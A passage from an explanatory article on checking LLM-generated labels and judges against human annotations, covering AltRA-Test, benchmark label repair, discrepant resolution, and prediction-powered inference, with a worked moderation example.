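A model may also pass because it outperformed careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers always to report how well their annotators agreed. They also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model under their test always returns the majority's label. Passing therefore gives a team little assurance that the model reflects minority opinions.

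### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same items, but crowdworkers may label only a few each, and many datasets don't record who assigned which label. The same three researchers and several colleagues designed a newer test, AltRA-Test, for these cases. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) report in *ALTRA-TEST* that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected did not meet the earlier tests' requirements.

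AltRA-Test measures how agreement within a panel changes when a model replaces one of its members. For each item, the evaluator draws three human labels at random, then calculates the panel's agreement over all the items, usually with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows different people to label different items. The evaluator then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the model's label and calculates agreement again. The evaluator repeats this several hundred times, drawing a new sample of items and labels each time, to show how much the result varies by chance.

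The model passes if it does not reduce agreement by more than a small margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The default margin is 10% of the disagreement among people. If people's alpha is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30 and the margin is 0.03, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.67. If people's alpha is 0.90, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.89. The mixed panel must exceed this threshold in about 95% of the repeated draws.

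Correcting for chance helps with rare labels. If the three annotators agreed completely on the company's 1,000 replies, adding the model would cut alpha from 1.00 to 0.68, and the model would fail.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. It accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the models that were less accurate. They also checked it on their one real dataset with independent correct answers, a set of small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

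Across all 20 datasets and 18 models, 71 of 201 pairings passed. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed when guessing star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none did when rating hate speech, loneliness or how persuasive an argument was.

The researchers state two limits of AltRA-Test. It can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the human annotators, because alpha, like kappa, counts a shared error as agreement. A pass also means little when people barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In the simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once people's alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. One of their datasets, of preferences between synthetic voices, had an alpha of 0.01. A model could replace an annotator there without harm, but only because the human labels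 contained almost no common signal.

### Fixing the rule and breaking down the results

A team that chooses its measure, allowance and prompt after seeing the results can usually find a combination that passes. When Omar and colleagues let each model use whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, the number of passes rose from 71 to 95. Some of the extra passes may reflect better prompts, but more attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A team can avoid this by using one set of items to choose a prompt and testing that prompt once on another set.

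The pass rule should reflect how the team will use the labels. The moderation company might require the model to find at least 70% of harmful replies and wrongly flag no more than 2% of harmless ones. The rule should also allow for the size of the sample. If the sample has 50 harmful replies, the model would have to find at least 42 of them for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to be above 70%.

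The team should then apply the rule to each part of the data that matters. If it will use the labels to rank several chatbots, it should check the error rates on each chatbot's replies. A model that misses 10% of the harm from one chatbot and 50% from another will favour the second.

Breaking down the results by annotator group can also change whether a model passes. Omar and colleagues used DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety. Four models passed when the panels drew on all 123 people. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three, including the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx annotators.

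These failures were narrow, and a model tested 13 times is more likely to fail once by chance. They are a reason to collect more labels from Latinx annotators before relying on those models, but they don't prove that the models' labels ignore the group's views. Still, the researchers' simulations show that a pooled test can hide such a problem. When annotators came from a large group and a small group with different opinions, a model that followed the large group usually passed. A model that followed a heavily outnumbered group rarely passed, even if its labels reflected that group's opinions more accurately than the average person's labels reflected their own group's.

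When labels record opinions, a model can also agree with people too closely, hiding real differences in opinion. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which fails a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This version needs far more data. With 300 simulated items, it accepted models that were exactly as noisy as people only about half the time.

### When rankings agree and labels don't

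Some teams skip these checks because systems rank in nearly the same order under the model's labels as under people's, as often happened at TREC.

A ranking can stay correct even when many labels are wrong. Suppose four filters are truly 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% accurate, and we flip 30% of the labels in the answer key at random. Each filter now matches the key when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped. The filters score 68%, 64%, 60% and 56% on average, so their order is unchanged and, with enough items, tau is 1. But if 5% of the replies are really harmful, the corrupted key marks 32% as harmful, and its kappa with the original is only 0.11. This makes it useless for counting harmful replies or finding examples of them for training.

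The ranking holds because the errors affect all four filters alike. Tau is therefore a poor way to choose between labelling models, since labels that differ in accuracy can have similar tau. Rahmani and colleagues compared the 42 sets of model labels they had collected and found that most fell within a narrow range of tau but differed much more in kappa.

A team that needs only a ranking can reasonably accept lower agreement on individual labels. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests a minimum tau of 0.9, because two independent sets of human labels for a 1990s TREC task produced a tau of 0.8956 with a kappa of 0.52. Human labels are the right comparison, but tau also depends on how closely matched the systems are, so a team should measure the tau between two groups of people labeling its own items.

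### Whether the conclusion changes

Evaluators ultimately want to know whether they would reach the same conclusion with either set of labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Model Hacking*, using 37 labelling tasks from published social science research, such as identifying the political leaning of a text. They had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels.

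The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. One was that British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion based on model labels as wrong if those labels showed a significant difference where the human labels didn't, showed none where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

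Testing whether one chatbot gives more harmful replies than another has the same structure, and the result could be wrong if the labelling model misses more of one chatbot's harmful replies than the other's. Suppose two chatbots each give 50 harmful replies in 1,000. The labelling model detects 80% of the first chatbot's, which are blunt, but only 40% of the second's, which are subtle. It therefore counts 40 harmful replies from the first and 20 from the second, and the difference would be statistically significant on a standard test.

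In the study, GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Baumann and colleagues gave the two kinds of case equal weight and put the overall rate of wrong conclusions at 31% for the best models. The rate was 50% for the smallest models, only slightly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by at least 40% on average.

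Some of these errors arise because the study treats the result from human labels as the truth. A result just below the significance threshold might land just above it if other people labelled the texts. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold, where false positives approached 70%, but they remained frequent far from it, and the estimates stayed largely stable when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models are also older than today's best. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the error rate of Meta's Llama models by only five points.

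More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, half the conclusions drawn from a model's labels were wrong even though its F1 was 0.93. The researchers found no significant link between how well people agreed on a task and how often model labels led to wrong conclusions. Passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee a correct conclusion either. That test measures how often a model's labels match people's, but a few errors can create a false difference if they fall mostly on one side of a comparison.

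Human labels offered the best protection against wrong conclusions. When the researchers used only 100 randomly chosen human labels, the false positive rate fell to around 10%. Adding those labels to uncorrected model labels left the rate at 30% or more. A sample that small misses many real differences, but with 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. Statistical corrections that combine the two kinds of label also controlled false positives but missed more real differences. Using a human-labelled sample to choose the best model for each task improved results by about four points over always using GPT-4o.

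The study also measured how easily someone could get a result they wanted. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 70%. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try. An evaluator can also run the final comparison twice on the human-labelled sample, once with the human labels and once with the model's, to see whether the same system wins.

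## Correcting old human labels with a model's help

The strongest reason for changing old human labels is that many of them are wrong. A model can flag suspicious labels for a few dollars. Many repair projects then ask people to check only the items where the model disagrees with the old label, so they miss every mistake the model shares with the original annotators.

### How often old labels are wrong

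In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for labelling errors in four datasets on factual consistency. Each item pairs a source with a short text, such as a summary or a chatbot's reply, and the label records whether the source supports the text. The researchers had GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 label 160 items from each dataset, using four prompts per model, and then averaged the models' confidence. The combined label differed from the original on 182 of the 640 items. Two of the researchers relabelled these items without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements.

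The researchers decided that 84 of the original labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 6.2% in a dataset of paraphrases to 21.2% in one of chatbot replies. In one case, the source called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled as unsupported. More than half of the models' objections failed, but the researchers upheld over two-thirds of those made with more than 95% confidence.

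Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. The paper's headline figure, that models may perform up to 15% better, is a relative gain on another measure, on which GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93 out of 1. DeBERTa, a small model that the researchers had trained on the datasets' original labels, did not gain and fell from second place to eighth out of nine. It had probably learned the annotators' mistakes, which the original labels counted as correct.

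Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, found even more errors in two datasets that test whether a model can translate English into formal logic. Two reviewers with mathematical training read all 275 items in one part of FOLIO and the first 100 test items in MALLS. They judged 42.5% of the FOLIO labels and 42% of the MALLS labels to be wrong. For example, one MALLS sentence says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its label reverses this to mean that every relaxing vacation includes both.

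GPT-4 wrote the MALLS labels, and the dataset's creators described the test items as human-checked, so the 42% figure is also a reason to be wary of labels that people only approve. The FOLIO figure looks worse than it is because some items are stories of about six sentences, and a single mistake makes the whole item wrong. The researchers estimated that roughly 18% of the individual sentences had errors.

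With the corrected labels, the accuracy of three current models rose by 11 to 23 points. The old labels had also hidden most of the gap between two of them. On FOLIO, Google's Gemma 4 led GPT-4o mini by 2.5 points before the repair and by 12.7 points after it. Part of the gain may have come from a tidied list of the logical symbols each model could use, which the models also received.

Even questions written by specialists need correcting. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. The experts passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer had been wrong. The share of wrong answers may be smaller than the roughly three-quarters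 of questions that were revised or marked uncertain, because some revised questions may only have needed clearer wording and some uncertain ones may be fine.

Models also attempted every question eight times, and the reviewers weighed the results alongside the experts' verdicts. The new version may therefore favour questions those models could answer. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are compared with rivals on such tests, so it matters which models they used for the checks.

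Error rates also depend on what a team counts as an error. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, report that 31.7% of labels were wrong in a sample of Twitter posts labelled for stance on topics such as abortion, and 48.7% in a sample labelled for hate speech. The original annotators had read one post at a time. The new annotators also read other posts by the same user and followed a new guideline, which for stance asked what the user believed instead of what the post expressed. A label can be right for one question and wrong for the other. The hate-speech sample had only 76 posts, which the researchers had picked because the original annotators disagreed about them. Changing the guideline this way creates a new dataset, and its publishers shouldn't describe every changed label as a correction.

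### Errors that people and the model share

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, which was on 458 of their 640 items (72%). Nobody re-examined these items, so any mistake shared by an annotator and the models would have remained.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed the items on which two models had disagreed with the annotators, and found that annotator mistakes accounted for 28.6% of o3-mini's supposed errors and 41.9% of GPT-4o's. It warns against concluding that the models are better than their scores suggest, because nobody had checked the items on which a model and the annotators agreed. On some of those items, both would be wrong and the model would have been marked correct.

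Suppose, for example, that the moderation company has 1,000 replies with old human labels for whether each one breaks its written policy. It is considering a language model as its filter, and uses the same model to look for errors in the labels. The human labels and the model are each wrong on 100 replies, including 60 that both get wrong. Experts then review the 80 replies on which the two disagree, and label them all correctly.

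| Replies | Number | Does the model match the old key? | What happens in the review | Does the model match the new key? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 860 | yes | Nobody looks | yes |
| Only the human label wrong | 40 | no | Experts correct the label | yes |
| Only the model wrong | 40 | no | Experts keep the label | no |
| Both wrong | 60 | yes | Nobody looks | yes |

The review raises the answer key's accuracy on the replies from 90% to 94%, but it makes the model's score less accurate. The model's true accuracy is 90%. It scored 92% against the old key, two points too high, and scores 96% against the new one, six points too high.

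Suppose a rival filter is also 90% accurate, but its errors are independent of both the annotators' and the model's. Its score against the new key is 85.2% (0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06). The company would conclude that the model is almost 11 points better, although the two filters are equally accurate. The rival scored 82% against the old key, ten points behind the model, so the expert review slightly increased the model's unfair advantage.

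The model's higher score isn't evidence that the experts judged the disputed labels correctly. If the company had settled the 80 disputes by flipping a coin, about 40 labels would have changed to match the model, and it would still have scored about 96%. When a model flags labels for review, the review can't lower its score, because every changed label changes to the model's answer.

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were in this position in the study by Nahum and colleagues, who used them to flag errors and then ranked them against the corrected labels. GPT-4 rose from third place to first and PaLM 2 from sixth to third. Much of the improvement was surely real, because the experts worked without seeing the labels and models that hadn't flagged errors also improved. One of these, a Mistral model, went from 62% to 68% accuracy. But the study can't show whether GPT-4 and PaLM 2 also benefited from errors they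 shared with the annotators.

The number of shared errors varies with the task and the model. Because Brunello and colleagues had reviewed every item, they could check the labels that a model had accepted as correct. Gemma 4 accepted about half of the labels in each dataset, and more than 97% of those were right. The published averages across the three models they tried imply that only about 90% of the accepted labels in FOLIO and MALLS were right. If 3% to 10% of the labels that Nahum and colleagues left unchecked were wrong, they missed 14 to 46 errors in addition to the 84 they found.

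### What medicine learned about disputed results

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new diagnostic test with an existing, imperfect one, and runs a third test, the resolver, on the samples where the two disagree. It then changes the existing test's results to match the resolver's and recalculates how well the new test did.

The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to revise their results by rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree. In its example, a new test and an existing one agree on 211 of 220 patients (95.9%). A resolver, used only on the other nine, agrees with the new test on eight, which raises the apparent agreement to 219 patients (99.5%). In the revised results, the new test seems to detect 45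 of 46 sick patients (98%). In fact, 51 patients are sick and the test detected only 44 of them (86%). Both tests missed the same six sick patients, and no one rechecked them because the tests agreed.

The FDA mainly objects that the revised table has no clear meaning. Some patients count as sick because the resolver found the disease, and others only because two imperfect tests agreed. The new test's results also help decide which patients get a third test, so they help set the standard it is judged against. In its guidance, the FDA also makes the point about the coin, that apparent agreement rises whatever the resolver is, because results can move from disagreement to agreement but never the other way.

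The guidance sets two conditions for an unbiased estimate. The resolver must be a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. The laboratory must also apply it to at least some of the patients on whom the two tests agreed. One acceptable design rechecks every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, then adjusts the results for the different sampling rates. If the laboratory uses a reference standard to recheck only the disagreements, it can learn which test is right more often, but not by how much.

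Twelve years later, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, similarly reported that experts typically advise against discrepant resolution because its estimates are biased. Newer versions also recheck some cases where the original results agree, but the review calls for more research into whether this removes enough of the bias. That caution is reasonable when the resolver is imperfect, as it often is in the methods the review covers.

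The first condition is hard to meet for many datasets. The two experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues agreed on only 76% of items before discussing their differences, and on 93% afterwards. Cheaper reviewers would have been worse. The team also paid $572 for 1,200 labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and those workers agreed with each other barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.07), even though the researchers had rejected almost half of their work. Asking the flagging model to reconsider, or a related model to settle the dispute, does not meet the condition at all. When a label records an opinion, no expert can be the reference standard for it.

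The second condition costs money but isn't difficult to meet. Dataset publishers can also use a model that they don't plan to evaluate to flag errors. Test manufacturers lack this option because they have to evaluate the new test itself.

### A sounder way to repair a dataset

The flagging model should not be one of the systems under test or related to any of them. Shared errors will remain in the key, but they are less likely to favour a particular system. It also helps if the flagging model has never seen the dataset. Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that had memorised the old labels would tend to repeat their errors instead of detecting them.

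Using several flagging models finds more errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 popular benchmarks by inspecting every item that at least one of several leading models got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. This method misses an error only if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Models from different companies often share errors, so Vendrow and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds.

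Next, the team draws a random sample of the items on which the flagging model and the old labels agree, and shuffles them in with the disputed ones. Reviewers should see neither label and should not know which items are in dispute. If the queue held only disputed items, reviewers would know that every old label was under suspicion. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, used a weaker check. A reviewer looked at 64 model-assisted annotations with the originals in view and endorsed the main category in 84% of cases. The paper calls this agreement with the annotations, not accuracy, and notes that the sample deliberately contained extra errors, so it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

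The team should then report how often the reviewers found the agreed label to be wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which labels mistakes in reasoning about audio, had two people check a sample of the items on which two labelling models had agreed. It reports that the two people agreed with each other on where the mistakes were more than 95% of the time, and treats this as evidence that the models' labels are reliable. But two reviewers can agree that a label is wrong, so a team should judge reliability by how often the reviewers agree with the models' labels.

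In the moderation company's case, a random 100 of the 920 agreed replies would contain about six or seven shared errors. Suppose the reviewers find seven. The company can estimate that 7% of all the agreed labels are wrong, and work out the model's true accuracy from the agreed replies it got right and the 40 disputes it won:

(920 × 0.93 + 40) / 1,000 = 89.6%

This is close to the true 90% and far from the 96% that the model scores against the repaired key. The company can estimate the rival's accuracy in the same way, by counting how often it is right on the sampled agreements and on the disputed replies, then weighting the two rates by 92% and 8%. Correcting the seven labels without this calculation would achieve little, because more than 50 shared errors would remain among the unsampled replies.

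A hundred items are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If seven are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. If none are, it could still be about 3%. *IncompeBench* (2026), a music-search dataset whose reviewers worked without seeing the model's labels, chose its sample size with a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected rate and e is the margin of error. With p at 0.5, the most cautious assumption, and a margin of five points, the required sample is 385 items. To measure a shared-error rate of 6.5% to within two points in a large dataset, a team would need to check about 580 agreed items. Before the review, the team should decide what rate would make it read the whole dataset.

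Finally, the team should publish the old labels beside the new ones and report every system's score against both sets. Readers can then see whether the model that flagged the labels, and models related to it, gained more than other systems. Brunello and colleagues released both versions of each label and explained every correction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath, also kept the old version available. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would wait for human review. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total.

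### Reviewing everything or only the flagged items

Flagging costs very little. Nahum and colleagues paid about $4.50 to run one prompt on all 640 items with GPT-4 and about 15 cents with PaLM 2, so all eight runs cost less than $20. Nearly all the expense is the experts' time, which depends on how many items they read. The table compares the company's options, assuming its experts make no mistakes. The margins are for 95% confidence.

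| What the experts read | Replies read | Wrong labels left in the key | Model's accuracy appears to be | Rival's accuracy appears to be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 92% | 82% |
| Disagreements only | 80 | 60 | 96% | 85.2% |
| Disagreements and 100 random agreements | 180 | 53 or 54 | about 90%, ± 4 points | about 90%, ± 5 points |
| 180 replies chosen at random | 180 | about 82 | about 90%, ± 4 points | about 90%, ± 4 points |
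| Everything | 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Reviewing only the disagreements is by far the most efficient way to remove errors. The experts correct one label for every two replies they read, compared with one for every ten if they read at random. This works well for cleaning training data, where the aim is to have fewer wrong labels. But the corrected labels are a poor basis for comparing systems if those systems include the flagging model or a related model.

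If the company only wants to know which filter is better, it can skip the flagging model, read 180 random replies and score both filters on those alone. The estimates would be at least as precise as those from reading the 80 disagreements and 100 agreements, and the calculation would be simpler. Flagging is worth the extra work when the company also wants to keep and improve the full dataset.

Brunello and colleagues report that flagging reduced review work by much more. Gemma 4 judged each old label and wrote a replacement for any it didn't accept, and a simulated reviewer then corrected the most suspicious items first. FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer read about 20% of it, compared with 76% for a reviewer who started from the original labels and read them in random order. On MALLS, reading 5% was enough.

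However, these figures include replacements that Gemma wrote and no one reviewed, and they assume a perfect reviewer. When the researchers ran the same method on logic exercises whose labels were already correct, the models' replacements introduced errors into up to 5% of the exercises. A publisher who uses model-written replacements to reduce the amount of review should identify them as model labels. The researchers advise testing the method on a small sample before relying on it for a new dataset or model.

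People can usually review every item in a test set of a few hundred. Two people did this for the 375 items from FOLIO and MALLS, each reading half and then checking the other's half. If a dataset is too large for that, the publisher can have people review every item in a random subset and use that subset to compare systems. For the rest, people can review only the flagged items, which takes less work, as long as the publisher marks those labels accordingly.

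## Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A company that has people label a random subset of its data can score systems on that subset alone, but this ignores the model labels on the rest. To use both, it can have a model label every item, subtract the human average from the model's average on the subset, and then subtract that difference from the model's average over all items. This corrects only the average, so it is useful for estimating how often a chatbot gives unsafe replies, but individual replies may still be mislabeled.

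### Subtracting the measured error

Survey statisticians have long used this calculation for averages and call it the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and gave the approach the name that AI researchers now use. For an average:

corrected estimate = mean model label on the large set − mean of (model label − human label) on the human sample

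In symbols, let f be a model label and y a human label, each 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. N items have only a model label and n have both:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − y)

Suppose an LLM judge marks 12% of 5,000 replies from the moderation company's chatbot as unsafe. The company draws 400 more replies at random from the same traffic and has both people and the judge label them. People mark 64 as unsafe (16%) and the judge marks 48 (12%), with 40 replies marked by both. The judge therefore missed 24 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 8 safe ones, which made its rate 4 points too low. Subtracting this error from the judge's rate on the 5,000 replies gives a corrected rate of 12% − (12% − 16%) = 16%.

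Even if the judge is inaccurate, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the company repeated the exercise many times. The judge's figure for the 5,000 replies is off by the judge's average error. The 400 replies are a random sample of the same traffic, so the average error on them is the same in expectation, and subtracting it leaves the rate that people would have found.

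The quality of the judge affects the precision. The variance has two parts:

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(f − y) / n

The difference f − y is 1 on the 8 false alarms, −1 on the 24 misses and 0 on the other 368 replies, so its variance is 0.0784. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.1056 / 5,000 + 0.0784 / 400 = 0.000217, which gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone have a variance of 0.1344 and give a standard error of 1.8 points. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so having the judge label a million more replies would reduce the standard error only from 1.47 to 1.40 points.

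### Giving the judge less weight

The plain correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge. If a judge flags replies more or less at random, f − y varies more than y does, and the correction adds noise. A later version, known as PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

θ̂ = mean human label + λ × (mean model label on the large set − mean model label on the human sample)

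Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 gives the human average. The estimate is most precise when λ equals the covariance of the human and model labels divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the model labels. In the example, that is 0.0808 / (1.08 × 0.1056) = 0.71, which lowers the standard error to 1.4 points. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as the human labels alone, but a company has to estimate that weight from the same small set of human labels.

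### The older correction

Epidemiologists had a related problem, which was to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard solution in 1978. It uses the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears):

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

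The company's judge detected 40 of 64 unsafe replies (a sensitivity of 62.5%) and cleared 328 of 336 safe ones (a specificity of 97.6%). The formula gives (0.12 + 0.976 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.976 − 1), which is again 16%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to LLM judges and gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the sensitivity, the specificity and the observed rate. By its variance formula, the standard error here is 2.1 points, which is larger than with the human labels alone.

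| Method | Estimated unsafe rate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, 5,000 replies | 12% | 0.5 points | none would match it, because it is biased |
| 400 human labels alone | 16% | 1.8 points | 400 |
| Plain correction | 16% | 1.5 points | about 620 |
| Weighted correction | 16% | 1.4 points | about 700 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 16% | 2.1 points | about 300 |

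The uncorrected figure is the only wrong one, although it looks the most precise. The others all give 16% because the judge happened to flag 12% of each set. If it had flagged 14% of the 5,000, the plain correction would give 18.0%, the weighted one 17.4% and the older formula 19.3%.

Lee and colleagues work out when the older formula beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even with unlimited judge labels and a true rate of 50%, where the formula does best. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

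A company can score its moderation filter the same way, by replacing "unsafe" with "the filter matches the label". Each filter needs a separate correction, because model-generated labels can make one filter's score too high and another's too low.

### How much human work the judge can save

In the example, the weighted correction makes 400 human labels as informative as about 700. Dorner and colleagues prove that there is a ceiling on this kind of saving. When both labels are yes/no and the human sample is random, no unbiased method that relies only on the two sets of labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than

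1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. In the example ρ² is 0.46, so the limit is 1.85, however many replies the judge reads.

Their best-known result, which concerns leading systems, is that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the system under test succeeds. This limits the saving to a factor of two. For example, if a chatbot is safe 95% of the time and a judge flags every unsafe reply but also an equal number of safe ones, the judge is right on 95% of replies, but half its flags are wrong. ρ² is then 0.47, which limits the saving to a factor of 1.9.

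The moderation company's case does not meet this assumption, because its judge agrees with people on 92% of replies while the chatbot is safe on only 84%. Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit for such cases. When the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system has failures, as here, the limit rises from two to four. The judge's actual correlation still keeps the saving below 1.85. If the company improved the chatbot until only 5% of its replies were unsafe, and the judge still erred on 8%, the factor-of-two limit would apply. The assumption therefore becomes easier to meet as systems improve, unless judges improve as fast.

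High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels will be needed. If 5% of replies are unsafe and a judge flags 5% at random, it will agree with people about 90% of the time and report the right overall rate, but the company couldn't know the rate was right without estimating it from human labels.

On MMLU and the chatbot test MT-Bench, the limits that Dorner and colleagues calculated were nearly all below two, and often well below it. The exception was a leading model judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of a yes or no helped, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged stronger or slightly weaker models.

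Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task itself. For example, a judge with a correct reference answer may only have to compare two texts. A company with plenty of training data may also be able to build a specialised judge. The method saves more when evaluating weak systems, which companies still deploy because they are cheap. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limits apply when crowdworkers stand in for experts.

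### Small human samples

Several papers from 2026 compare these estimates when human labels are scarce. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,000 items with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. The weighted correction and a close relative gave the narrowest confidence intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain correction's. The sensitivity-specificity formula did worst. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, its intervals were about ten times as wide as the weighted correction's, because the formula then divides by only 0.2.

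They found the same order on real votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three rivals. Each pair had 414 to 494 contests, and they used human labels for a random tenth of them. Intervals for a win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with weighting, 35 to 44 with the plain correction and 76 to 96 with the older formula. In half of the combinations of judge and rival, intervals based on uncorrected judge labels never contained the true rate. But the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were weak predictors of these votes. Their published error rates imply that ρ² was about 0.2 at best, so the 40 to 50 human labels alone would have done nearly as well.

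Two other studies of weak judges reach the same conclusion. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with workers' ratings. With the plain correction, its estimates were up to 1.8 times as spread out as those from human labels alone, a loss of precision equivalent to discarding more than two-thirds of the human labels. With weighting, the spread was 0.96 to 1.02 times that from human labels alone. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated models' win rates from 100 human preferences and a large set of automatic scores. The plain correction was typically wrong by about 70 percentage points, compared with 4 for human labels alone, probably because some of the raw scores were on a different scale from the win rates. Rescaling the scores first removed the problem, but the mean squared error was then only 2.4% lower than with human labels alone.

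A company should therefore use a weighted correction by default, and check the correlation before expecting much from it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests thresholds based on simulations. A squared correlation of 0.4 is worth about 1.5 times the human labels, and below 0.2 the judge isn't worth using. He recommends at least 30 human labels for each system, and his software refuses to report a correction with fewer than 15. For planning, he gives a formula for the effective number of human labels:

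effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / total items))

For the moderation company this is 400 / (1 − 0.46 × 0.926), or about 697, in line with the table.

Thirty labels are too few to measure rare failures. If 5% of replies are unsafe, a random sample of 30 will contain no unsafe reply about a fifth of the time.

Arawjo also argues against skipping the correction when agreement is high. In one of his simulations, a strongly biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 with people, yet tests on its raw labels found a difference between identical systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. In a constructed example with scores out of 25, a judge agreed closely with human scores but favoured long answers, and it rated a plain-writing prompt 0.08 points below the original. Correcting the scores with fifteen human labels per prompt put the plain-writing prompt 1.43 points ahead (the simulated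 truth was 1.5).

### Limits on the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives up strict unbiasedness to gain precision. It looks for the unsafe rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate that best explain the human and model labels, but only allows judge error rates that are plausible given the human sample. In the worked example, it would restrict the judge's sensitivity to between roughly 55% and 69%. This prevents a small human sample from producing absurd estimates of the judge's error rates and therefore of the unsafe rate.

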